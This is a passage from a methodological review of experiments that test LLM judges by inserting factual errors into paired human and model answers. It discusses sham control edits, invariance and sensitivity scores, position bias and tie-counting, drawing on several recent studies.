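### A worked example

Suppose a student on a US contracts course asks when an offer is irrevocable, and for how long. A professor and a model might answer like this:

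| Human answer | Model answer |
|---|---|
| You can usually take an offer back until someone accepts it. But if they paid you to keep it open, that's an option contract and you're bound. Merchants are bound for free if they promise in a signed writing to keep an offer for goods open, though I think only for three months at most. | An offeror can generally revoke an offer at any time before acceptance, but there are two common exceptions. Under an option contract, the offeree gives consideration to keep the offer open. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant's signed written promise to keep an offer for goods open is binding without consideration, for up to three months. |

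Consideration is something given in return for a promise, such as a payment. Both answers make the same four claims:

- An offeror can usually revoke an offer until someone accepts it.
- Paying for an option makes the offer binding.
- A merchant's signed promise to keep an offer open is binding without payment.
- The merchant's promise is binding for no more than three months.

The third claim is central to the rule about merchants, which makes it a tempting but poor choice to falsify. If the editor changed "without consideration" to "only with consideration", the merchant's promise would become just another option contract. The model answer would then give the number of exceptions as two but describe the same one twice. The human answer doesn't give a number, so the same falsehood would be harder to spot there. Changing a central claim often causes this problem, because the rest of a good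 answer depends on it.

The three-month limit is a better target because the student asked how long, and both answers state the limit only once, at the end. Changing "three" to "six" makes both answers false in the same way and leaves their word counts unchanged. Someone other than the editor can confirm the correct limit in section 2-205 of the Code. The question needs to specify US law, because the UN convention on international sales has no such limit.

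The one remaining difference is that the professor wrote "I think", and a judge could reasonably forgive a tentative mistake more readily than a confident one. Deleting those words from the professor's answer, or adding them to the model's, would change that answer's style. The experimenter can leave both answers alone and record the hedge, or look for another claim that both state with equal confidence.

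### When a model rewrites the whole answer

A language model can insert errors into hundreds of pairs, but if it rewrites a whole human answer, it may also change the style. "Merchants are bound for free" may become "A merchant's promise is binding without consideration", and "I think" may disappear. The corrupted human answer would then contain a false claim in a model's style. Rewriting the model answer would probably change its style much less, so the two corruptions would no longer be comparable.

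This could even reverse the apparent effect of an error. Suppose style accounts for the model answer's entire advantage in the clean pair, and the rewrite gives the human answer the same style. For a judge with b = 1.5, corrupting the human answer would raise the preference rate to 82%, whereas an edit that left the style unchanged would raise it to 91%. For a judge with b = 0.4, the rate would fall from 70% to 60%, so the error would appear to make the judge favor the human answer.

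Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used a prompt that carries this risk. The prompt, written to produce training data rather than to test judges, tells a model to rewrite a correct answer "into a subtly incorrect version with 2-3 factual errors" that remains "fluent, confident, and plausible". Their method trains models to favour the factual answer in a pair, so false answers that sound good are useful training examples. In the largest improvement they report, GPT-4o-mini rated 8.4% of a trained model's answers as hallucinated, down from 42.4% before training.

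A prompt that inserts a factual error could also change the answer's tone. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that people may prefer a confident, elaborate answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to the bare correct answer, "Canberra". If the prompt made a hesitant professor sound confident, the corrupted answer's more appealing style could offset its lost accuracy. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores with human annotations but report no human check of the false versions.

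A more careful prompt may help. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a benchmark of academic knowledge statements, uses a prompt that requires false statements to match the correct ones in style, language and terminology. But the experimenter still has to check that the output meets those requirements, and a second language model may not be able to do this reliably. *FACTWASH* (2026) studied AI rewrites that turn hearsay into plain fact. In one test on real notes that an AI system had saved for later use, an LLM judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had flagged as misleading. The judge's explanations often correctly noted that the core fact had survived, but this didn't settle whether the note was misleading. A stronger model did better but still fell short of the human labeller. The test used only one set of instructions, so a prompt that specifically mentions hedges might improve the results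 further.

Older methods replace individual words instead of rewriting the text. *GO FIGURE* (2020) used rules to swap names for others of the same type, change pronouns and negate verbs, but left control of length to future work. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* used word replacement to imitate mistakes in Japanese text, including wrong digits and units. For names, it generated alternatives with a language model and used another program to keep only those in the same category as the original.

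Rules like these can produce absurd errors. For example, a program that matches names only on the category "person" may replace Wrench with Napoleon. A sensible compromise is to have a person or a language model propose only the replacement words and have a program insert them into both answers. This keeps the error plausible and the rest of the text unchanged.

### Errors that differ in number or visibility

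Even a plausible edit can give the two answers unequal errors. A prompt that allows two or three errors might result in two in the human answer and three in the model answer. For the judge with b = 1.5, the extra error would lower the rate at which it prefers the model answer, when both are corrupted, from 70% to 34%. An experimenter who believed the errors were balanced would attribute the lower rate to the judge.

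Dobrowolska and colleagues set the number of errors at 10–40% of the steps in a pathway, so longer pathways received more errors. This keeps error density similar, but it would usually put more errors in the model answer when that answer is longer. Putting one matched error in each answer avoids this.

The visibility of errors is harder to equalise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare original answers with corrupted copies that were almost identical except for the error. It chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of error.

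The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash try to improve the corrupted answers, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. In 205 cases it fixed the error only with feedback. The two improved versions could also differ in many other ways, and the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Otherwise it chose the version with the error or declared a tie. The errors in these 205 cases were probably harder than average, because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix them without feedback, so the other differences between the versions may explain only part of the drop.

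Comparing a professor's answer with a model's is much more like the second test than the first. A judge that spots nearly every error in almost identical copies may still miss the same errors when the whole text differs.

An error's position can also matter. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, worked solutions to maths problems. When the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, corrupting their last third lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Without that line, the same kind of corruption lowered it by only 4 points. The study tested how models use written reasoning, not how they judge answers, and the effect may not carry over to large judges, since a 32-billion-parameter model followed a false final line over correct reasoning only about 1% of the time. It still makes sense to put the error in the same part of both answers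 where possible, because a judge may be more likely to notice a false opening "Yes" than a false detail in the last sentence.

### How an output limit created a false finding

In July 2026 Serkan Ballı described how faulty corruptions had led him to a convincing but false result about judges. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* began as a study of bias in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, DeepSeek read a short Wikipedia passage and wrote two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. Three judges, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, then judged which answer was more faithful. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark.

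The judges had to reply with only a letter or number, so Ballı limited their output to five tokens, the word fragments that models produce. His code mistakenly applied the same limit when DeepSeek wrote the false answers. None of DeepSeek's outputs was a usable false answer, and they averaged 2.1 words. Of these outputs, 81.0% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the supposedly correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments.

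This was not visible in the overall scores. GLM scored about 0.64 on 500 Turkish items and 0.96 on the English ones. The gap had already appeared with 50 items, and Ballı attributed it to GLM apparently having been trained on relatively little Turkish. He then had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM scored 0.61 on 200 pairs by DeepSeek and 1.00 on the pairs by Gemini. But the code for Gemini had no five-token limit, and Gemini's false answers averaged 46.9 words, so the scores did not prove that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular, although they seemed to.

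More data, a plausible explanation and a controlled experiment had all made Ballı more confident in a false result. He found the fault by reading the raw answers. He then raised the answer limit to 300 tokens, told DeepSeek to leave out conversational openings, and reran the tests.

| Measure on DeepSeek's Turkish pairs | With the fault | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Usable false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
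| Average length of false answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's selection accuracy | 0.61 (200 items) | 1.00 (80 items) |
| GLM's rate of choosing the factual answer | 0.845 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek's rate of choosing the factual answer | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Majority of the three judges choosing the factual answer | 0.962 | 1.00 |

The apparent weakness in Turkish disappeared, as did GLM's difficulty with DeepSeek's writing and DeepSeek's difficulty with its own. The selection figures need some care because Ballı's methods define selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2, but his results describe it as accuracy. GLM's rate of choosing the factual answer, which is easier to interpret, also recovered. With a perfect score on 80 items, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

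The fault distorted another result without creating it. In the test that adds a Markdown bullet to a correct answer, the preference for bullets depended on the answer's length:

| Judge | Chose the bullet, Turkish answers of 1–2 words | Chose the bullet, Turkish answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 43% | 81% |
| GLM | 89% | 65% |
| Gemini | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek seemed to slightly prefer plain text on the truncated answers, but it strongly preferred bullets on longer ones. The fault also made this preference look similar in both languages, because the correct answers in HaluEval averaged only 2.2 words. In a corruption experiment, an edit that shortens an answer could therefore change the strength of the judge's style preference as well as the answer's accuracy. The model answer's advantage, a, would then differ between conditions, although the simple formula treats it as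 constant.

### Checking the corruptions before running the judge

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw answers for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. Researchers should also report the average length of the answers, the share identical to the correct answer, and the share that begin with conversational filler or contain fewer than three words. If 10% or more of the answers are faulty, they should fix the problem or drop that set.

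He bases the sample size on the chance of seeing at least one faulty item. If a fraction p of the items is faulty, the number n needed to see one with confidence C is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check a random sample of 13 items when 30% are faulty, 21 when 20% are, and 44 when 10% are. A sample of 20 has only a 64% chance of including a fault that affects one item in twenty. These figures assume that the reader recognises every fault on sight. That is reasonable for an answer that stops after two words, but not for a subtle legal claim that was inserted as an error and turns out to be true. For an experiment on a few hundred answers, it is worth checking every edit.

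A program can do part of the checking when each false answer is an edit of a correct one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* takes its title from "test oracle", the software engineering term for a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of fifty Turkish sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20, which was almost certain to happen because the skipped sentences were unchanged. No such comparison is possible for a false answer that a model writes from scratch.

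For the question about irrevocable offers, a program can confirm that "three" became "six" in both answers and that every other character stayed the same, but not that the new claim is false. A change from "three months" to "3 months" would pass the same test without introducing an error, so someone still has to look up the law.

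## Control edits that change the wording but not the content

Changing "three months" to "six months" in an answer about merchants' offers makes the answer false, but it also changes the wording. Language models can react to changes in wording that don't affect the truth of an answer, and some give different verdicts when they read the same text twice. If a judge's verdict changes after a corruption, the false claim may therefore not be the reason.

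A control edit helps separate the reasons a verdict might change. The experimenter rewords the same passage by a similar amount without changing any of its claims, then measures how often the verdict still changes. Some papers call this a sham edit, like the sham operations in surgical trials, where surgeons make the incision but skip the treatment.

### What the control measures

The two answers about irrevocable offers both contain the words "keep an offer for goods open". Changing "keep" to "hold" swaps one four-letter word for another in the same sentence as the three-month limit, and the law stays the same. Suppose a judge compares three versions of the model answer with the same unedited human answer:

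| Version of the model answer | Preference rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.85 |
| Control edit ("hold") | 67% | 0.71 |
| Corruption ("six") | 61% | 0.45 |

With the error, the model answer loses 9 percentage points (0.40 on the logit scale) relative to the original, but 6 points (0.26) relative to the control, so about a third of the apparent penalty for the error would have appeared after any small edit.

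Running the original pair a second time also helps explain the drop. If the repeat comes out at 67% too, the judge is inconsistent, and the word "hold" probably didn't cause the drop.

A judge's inconsistency distorts some measures more than others. In a preference rate, random changes towards and away from the model answer mostly cancel out. Many studies instead count how often the verdict changes in either direction, so random changes add up. A judge that ignored the content and changed 10% of its verdicts at random would seem to detect 10% of errors. The control edits would reveal the problem, because the judge would also change its verdict on 10% of them.

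### Sham-adjusted preference

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) subtracts the effect of the control edit. In its benchmark, a language model receives four related machine-learning papers and proposes a small experiment, including the result that would refute its hypothesis. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges pairs of proposals and can declare a tie.

To check that the judge was responding to substance, the researchers took 20 cases and damaged one of three qualities at a time: the proposal's grounding in the supplied papers, its choice of a decisive metric, or its falsifiability. With obvious defects, the clean proposal won all 40 comparisons for each quality (20 cases, each in both orders). The researchers then inserted subtler defects, and for each case they also rewrote the same part of the proposal in a matching style without harming its content. The sham-adjusted preference is

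$$P(\text{clean wins} \mid \text{against corrupted}) - P(\text{clean wins} \mid \text{against sham})$$

A value of zero means that the judge prefers the clean proposal over a damaged one no more often than over a harmless rewrite.

| Quality damaged | Clean against sham | Sham-adjusted preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 40 ties out of 40 | 0.550 | 0.450–0.650 |
| Decisive metric | 40 ties out of 40 | 0.775 | 0.662–0.887 |
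| Falsifiability | 40 ties out of 40 | 0.537 | 0.425–0.650 |
| All three | 120 ties out of 120 | 0.621 | 0.567–0.679 |

The clean proposal never beat the sham, so there was nothing to subtract, and the adjusted preference is the share of comparisons in which the clean proposal beat a damaged one. In the other 38% or so, the judge declared a tie or chose the damaged proposal.

The paper describes one subtle corruption per case, which would give 40 verdicts. A preference of 0.537 would then require 21.5 wins, which is impossible. It matches 43 wins out of 80, so each case probably had two corruptions.

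All 40 verdicts were ties, but they are weaker evidence than 40 independent ties would be, because the judge saw the same 20 cases twice. By Ballı's formula for how many answers to check, finding no effect in 20 independent cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 13.9%. If sham edits swayed the judge in about one case in seven, an experiment of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding no effect. Treating the 40 verdicts as independent would lower the bound to about 7%, which is too optimistic. The main result holds even at the 13.9% bound, since subtracting 0.139 from the lowest adjusted preference leaves about 0.40.

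Allowing ties also made the sham check easier to pass. The prompt told the judge to choose a tie when two proposals were truly equivalent, and a harmless rewrite changes only the wording, so a judge that slightly preferred one version could still have chosen a tie. The same slight preference might decide a close case when a judge compares a person's answer with a model's, where the texts differ throughout.

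Wang and colleagues had to use reserve templates in 8 of the 20 cases because the first attempt at a subtle corruption or a sham sounded unnatural. Two validators agreed on what an edit had targeted in only 65.6% of 180 judgments. In a blind check for signs of editing, 14 of 362 responses identified one side as edited, and 13 of those were correct. Such detections were rare, but the judge may have been influenced by the same signs.

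The defects were also flaws in research proposals. A proposal that names a convenient metric instead of a decisive one is worse, but it doesn't assert anything false about the world. The preference of 0.621 is good evidence that the judge reacted to damaged content and not just to rewriting, but it doesn't estimate how often a judge would catch a wrong date or a reversed holding.

### Edits that turn out not to be harmless

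Changing the wording without altering anything important can be hard. In the worked example, an editor might replace "binding" with "enforceable", but lawyers distinguish the two because a contract can be valid yet unenforceable, for example if it was never put in writing. A judge with some legal knowledge could reasonably score the edited version differently.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on what the judge has to assess. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested systems that write peer reviews in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. A language model damaged the reasoning in nearly 150 papers, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or by shrinking a reported improvement without changing the conclusion drawn from it. As control edits that left the reasoning intact, they switched between active and passive voice and between American and British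 spelling, moved tables and captions, and added small spelling and grammar mistakes. The damaged reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews.

Spelling mistakes are a fair control when the judge is rating soundness, since they don't make an argument less valid. They would be a poor control if the judge were choosing the better answer overall, because a reader can reasonably prefer the one without mistakes.

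Longer edits are especially likely to change a claim by accident. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) studied programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. In a pilot, the researchers tried to rewrite 28 whole papers without changing their claims, and none of the rewrites passed the checks. The failed rewrites altered hedges, qualifications about novelty, or the distinction between planned and completed work. The researchers switched to editing single paragraphs, and 70.5% of the edits they could check passed. One of them then read 20 accepted changes of presentation without knowing how the programs had scored them, and judged all 20 valid. With only 20 edits, up to 13.9% of such changes could be faulty, by the same calculation as for the sham ties.

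*A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes an attempt to make control edits that lengthen scientific sentences without changing what they claim. The language model making the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which is itself a claim about the evidence. Human annotators judged that 67.4% of 46 length-changing edits had changed how much the sentence claimed. Three revisions of the prompt failed to fix this, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the rate to 10.9%.

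The annotators still disagreed about some of the repaired edits. One thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, but the other two almost never thought so. The researchers dropped both kinds of length-changing control. They had already removed a control that added hedges, because a hedge weakens the claim.

One kind of control keeps the answer the same and changes the date for which it is judged. An answer that names Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister is right if the question asks about 2023 but wrong if it asks about 2025. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used this method to test whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that has been replaced. They paired the same answer with a date before the replacement, when it was right, and a date after, when it was wrong.

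In the pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever the date in the question. It would have looked like an excellent judge if it had been tested only on wrong answers. The four judges in the main study accepted nearly all of the answers that cited the old standard correctly because the question gave an earlier date.

Shah and colleagues used a second control, in which the answer cited an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. These answers were correct because the older standard was still in force. The researchers matched the two sets of documents on features such as date and title similarity, but after running the judges, they noticed a difference they had not matched. Where titles were nearly the same, a replacement usually repeated much of the old standard's summary (a median similarity of 0.80), while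 an update did not (0.17). The control therefore did not rule out that a judge could have separated the two sets by how much the summaries resembled each other.

### Invariance and sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* treats the response to harmless edits and the response to meaningful ones as two separate properties of a judge. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of edits that should change the verdict after which it does change. If J(x) is the verdict on the original text and J(Tx) the verdict on the edited text, then

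$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for harmless edits}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

Each judge gets two scores from 0 to 1: how consistently it keeps its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and how consistently it changes its verdict when an edit changes the content. A judge that gives the same verdict to everything scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores (0, 1). Both are useless, but a test that uses only wording edits can't distinguish the first from a perfect judge, which would score (1, 1).

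The paper argues that no single number can replace the pair. An ordinary average certainly can't, since it gives both useless judges 0.5. But subtracting the rate of reactions to harmless edits, as Wang and colleagues do with their preferences, works better than the argument suggests:

$$R - (1 - S) = S + R - 1$$

This combined score is zero for both useless judges and above zero for any judge that reacts more often to changed content than to changed wording. But it hides a difference that matters to anyone using the judge. Score pairs of (0.95, 0.35) and (0.65, 0.65) both give 0.30, yet the first judge misses most meaningful changes, while the second catches more of them but also changes its verdict after about a third of the harmless ones.

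#### Why the study compares judges at similar invariance

A judge that changes its verdict after even the slightest edit will have a high R and a low S, so ranking judges by R alone favors such judges. The researchers therefore asked each judge for a numerical grade and converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off they chose. Moving the cut-off raises either S or R and lowers the other, so they compared the judges at cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

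The match is approximate. S ranges from 0.906 to 0.979 across the seven judges, partly because some used so few different grades that there were hardly any cut-offs to choose from. GLM-4.7 Flash, for instance, had only two possible cut-offs.

#### Why people decided which verdicts should change

The study's meaningful edits make a scientific claim go further than its evidence. If a language model decided which edits did that, it would discard the ones it failed to recognize, and a judge that missed the same edits would wrongly appear sensitive. In an early version of the study, a checking model had already discarded edits this way. It rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more forceful, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant.

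Three annotators independently compared each pair of sentences with the evidence and said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. They didn't know which sentence had been edited. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.2% of the time across 478 items. The researchers kept only kinds of edit with at least 75% agreement, a threshold they had set beforehand, and only items where the majority confirmed the intended effect. That left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

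Models from one family wrote the edits, models from a second family checked them for changes to the facts, style and length, and the judges came from other families. Otherwise, a judge might favour an edited sentence because a related model had written it, or miss a flaw that a related model had also missed when checking. Using separate families doesn't rule out blind spots common to all language models, which is another reason to have people decide.

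### What the seven judges noticed

On average, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319).

| Judge | S | R | R − (1 − S) | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 | 100% |
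| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 97% |

Llama 4 Scout behaves almost like a judge that never changes its verdict, so a study that tested only harmless edits would have ranked it joint first.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity but still missed 44% of the meaningful edits. It was also by far the least consistent, repeating its grade only 41% of the time at the temperature setting meant to minimise randomness. Inconsistency can't explain most of its lead in sensitivity, because random changes should affect harmless edits too, and its verdict changed after only 8.3% of those.

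Edits that widened a claim, for example from "some" to "all", changed the judges' verdicts 38.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for edits that made a claim more forceful without widening it. All seven judges showed a gap in the same direction. Removing a hedge had the smallest effect, at 21.0%. The researchers checked whether length could explain the gap and found that the judges' slight preference for longer sentences tended to narrow it.

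These results don't measure how often judges detect false facts, because both sentences in a pair had to state the same facts. The researchers discarded pairs if annotators thought the facts differed, but a factual corruption experiment needs that kind of edit. A judge with an R of 0.3 for exaggeration could do much better on a wrong date. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly all the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted in almost identical copies, but it is also a stronger judge, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the kind of error.

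All seven judges are also smaller and cheaper than their developers' best models, so the average may understate what a leading model would detect. S, however, is probably too high, because the surviving control edits changed formatting, formality and clause order, but none tested length, one of the best-known influences on LLM judges.

Some of the paper's claims go beyond its evidence. For example, the abstract reports that pressure to be accurate increases one kind of exaggeration and decreases the other, but the body lists that experiment as not yet run.

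### Earlier measurements of sensitivity

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether judges change their verdicts when they should and how they respond to harmless edits. Two years later, the introduction to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* incorrectly claimed that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had measured the first of these.

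One study had GPT-4-Turbo damage its own answers in 22 ways, including wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed facts. Graduate students reviewed the edits and counted one as an error only if the answer should lose marks for it. The final set of 2,400 altered answers contained 483 with factual errors and 516 with harmless changes. Some of the harmless changes were failed attempts to insert an error, and others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

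The published figures give the share of edits that left the verdict unaffected. Turning them round gives the share that affected it, here for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| How GPT-4-Turbo judged | Factual errors | Harmless edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, score only | 33% | 17% | 16 points |
| One answer, explanation and score | 46% | 29% | 17 points |
| One answer, with a grading rubric | 27% | 4% | 23 points |
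| Two answers, verdict only | 48% | 7% | 41 points |
| Two answers, explanation and verdict | 54% | 26% | 28 points |
| Two answers, one named quality and detailed rules | 58% | 28% | 30 points |

When a judge compares two answers, a bare verdict performs better than detailed rules once reactions to harmless edits are subtracted. The detailed rules caught the most factual errors, 58% against 48% for the bare verdict, but they also made the judge four times as likely to react to a harmless edit.

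The contrast is sharper when the judge can see the original answer as a reference. In that test, Doddapaneni and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B withheld full marks from 99% of the answers with factual errors, and GPT-4-Turbo from 89%. But Llama also withheld them from 87% of the harmless edits, compared with 37% for GPT-4-Turbo, so its high rate on factual errors mostly reflects harsh marking.

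*A Judge Should Know What Changed* later narrows its claim. It acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of edit comes from a 2020 method for testing language models, and that a study of judges for images and text had already made edits meant to change a verdict. It still claims to be the first to measure S and R together on text, with people deciding which verdicts should change. The students who vetted the 2024 edits had already done most of that, and the paper cites neither their study nor the one by Dycke and Gurevych.

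Other researchers treat such tests as an established line of work. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting LLM judges, specifies how the verdict should respond to each type of edit and cites the 2024 study as an example of testing judges on text with known defects.

The newer study improves on the older one by comparing judges at similar levels of invariance and by using separate model families to write, check and judge the edits. In the older study, from 2024, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, inserted the errors and judged the results.

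Neither study closely matches its harmless edits to its factual errors. Many of the harmless edits in the 2024 study were paraphrases, which SciStyleBench, a more recent benchmark, also uses as a control. A paraphrase can change most of the words in an answer, while a wrong number changes only one. A judge that reacts to 7% of paraphrases might react much less often to one-word changes that preserve the facts, but this can only be determined by testing such changes directly.

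## Answer order, ties and sample size

Experimenters usually show the judge each pair of answers in both orders to guard against position bias. They then match each verdict to an answer, because "the first one" means the model answer in one prompt and the human answer in the other.

### Combining the two orders

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if the verdicts from both orders agree, and a tie otherwise. An alternative is to average the two verdicts. If the judge has to name a winner and a tie counts as half a win, both methods give the same preference rate. They can differ if the judge is allowed to declare a tie, because a win in one order and a tie in the other counts as 0.75 of a win under averaging but 0.5 under the paper's rule.

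A judge that always picks the first answer chooses the model answer in exactly one of the two orders. Its preference rate, averaged over both orders, is therefore 50% whether the pair is clean or one or both answers are corrupted. These rates make the judge look indifferent to both style and errors. Its order consistency, the share of pairs in which it chooses the same answer in both orders, is zero. Researchers need to report consistency alongside the preference rate, preferably for each condition.

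Milder position bias also shrinks the measured effect of an error. Suppose position alone decides 30% of pairs, and in the rest a corruption lowers the preference rate from 70% to 50%. The rate averaged over both answer orders then falls from 64% to 50%, so a 20-point effect looks like a 14-point one.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, treat position bias as a shift in the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B. If θ is the judge's preference for A and β its preference for the first position, the log-odds in the two orders are

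$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

Adding the two equations isolates θ, and subtracting them isolates β. A single order gives only their sum. Suppose a judge chooses the model answer 91% of the time when it comes first and 34% when it comes second. Averaging the percentages gives 62.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 70%, which is how often this judge would choose the model answer without position bias.

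Judges normally return a verdict rather than a probability, so this calculation needs many pairs. A logistic model can do the calculation by including the order as a variable, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces to statistical work from the 1970s. With such a model, an experiment that uses only one order could still estimate the effect of an error, but its estimate of the clean advantage would include the position bias.

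### Two measurements of position bias

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. *Judging the Judges* calls it negligible, at 0.04 or less for all five of its judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges preferred the answer shown first on all five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality).

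Both scores run from −1, for a judge that always picks the second answer, to +1, for one that always picks the first. Ties count as zero. Mikhailov and colleagues' average was +0.14, but their judges varied widely:

| Judge | Position score | Chose first position both times | Chose second position both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
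| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| All twelve judges | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 appear in both studies and have almost no position bias in either. The largest bias scores in *PRIMEAPE* come from small or older models that the other study left out. But Llama 3.3 70B is also in both and scores at most 0.04 in one and +0.19 in the other.

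The difference in tasks probably explains Llama's scores. *Judging the Judges* measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Identical answers are easy to call a tie, so a judge has no need to choose by position. Mikhailov and colleagues used different answers to the same question, and a judge may struggle to tell which of those is better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Language is an unlikely explanation, since the average score on the English pairs was +0.21.

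*Judging the Judges* distinguishes position bias on identical answers from sensitivity to order on real ones. When it swapped the answers in 400 real pairs and recorded disagreements as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers containing advertisements, swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average across eight judges, and the most stable judge had an error rate of 24.4%.

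A corruption experiment compares answers that differ throughout, so the result on identical answers is only weak evidence that answer order won't affect the verdicts. A position score near zero is also weak evidence, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but changed almost a third of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with order. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one reply per judge for each prompt, so they couldn't measure how often a judge would contradict itself on the same prompt. Asking each judge twice in the same order would measure this. Randomness alone wouldn't explain why the judges picked the first position in both orders more than three times as often as the second.

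### Forced choices and ties

A forced choice hides how often the judge has no preference. A judge that picks the model answer 70% of the time might prefer it in 70% of pairs and prefer the human answer in the rest. Or it might prefer the model answer in 40% of pairs, see no difference in 60%, and split those evenly. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases. In their simulation, replacing ties with random choices left the estimated share of ties about 10 percentage points too low, even after 1,000 comparisons.

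One false date might decide every pair in which the second judge had no preference, while the first judge might keep its favourites. Allowing the judges to declare ties when they compare the uncorrupted answers would distinguish the two judges.

The number of ties also depends on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues' human annotators called 72.4% of pairs ties for truthfulness but only 13.8% for overall quality. If ties were not allowed on truthfulness, judges would therefore have to pick a winner in many pairs where people saw no difference. The LLM judges declared ties far less often than the annotators.

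But a prompt that encourages ties can hide real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes three kinds of ties: those between answers with the same content, which are correct; those on close calls, where people often see no winner either; and those on pairs where people agree that one answer is better. Its strictest prompt told judges to ignore citations and presentation and required ties in many cases. On pairs where one answer had a gap in its supporting reasoning, GPT-5.5's rate of choosing the better answer fell by 98 points, to 2%. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was wrong, so most judges would probably notice a plain factual error even under such a prompt, though a subtle error might produce only a tie.

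How ties are counted can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that in 200 clean pairs the model answer wins 110, the human answer wins 50 and 40 are ties. After both answers are corrupted, the judge often picks neither, and the counts become 60, 20 and 120. The model answer's win rate rises from 69% to 75% if ties are excluded, but falls from 65% to 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

| How to count a tie | Clean pairs | Both corrupted | Change |
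|---|---|---|---|
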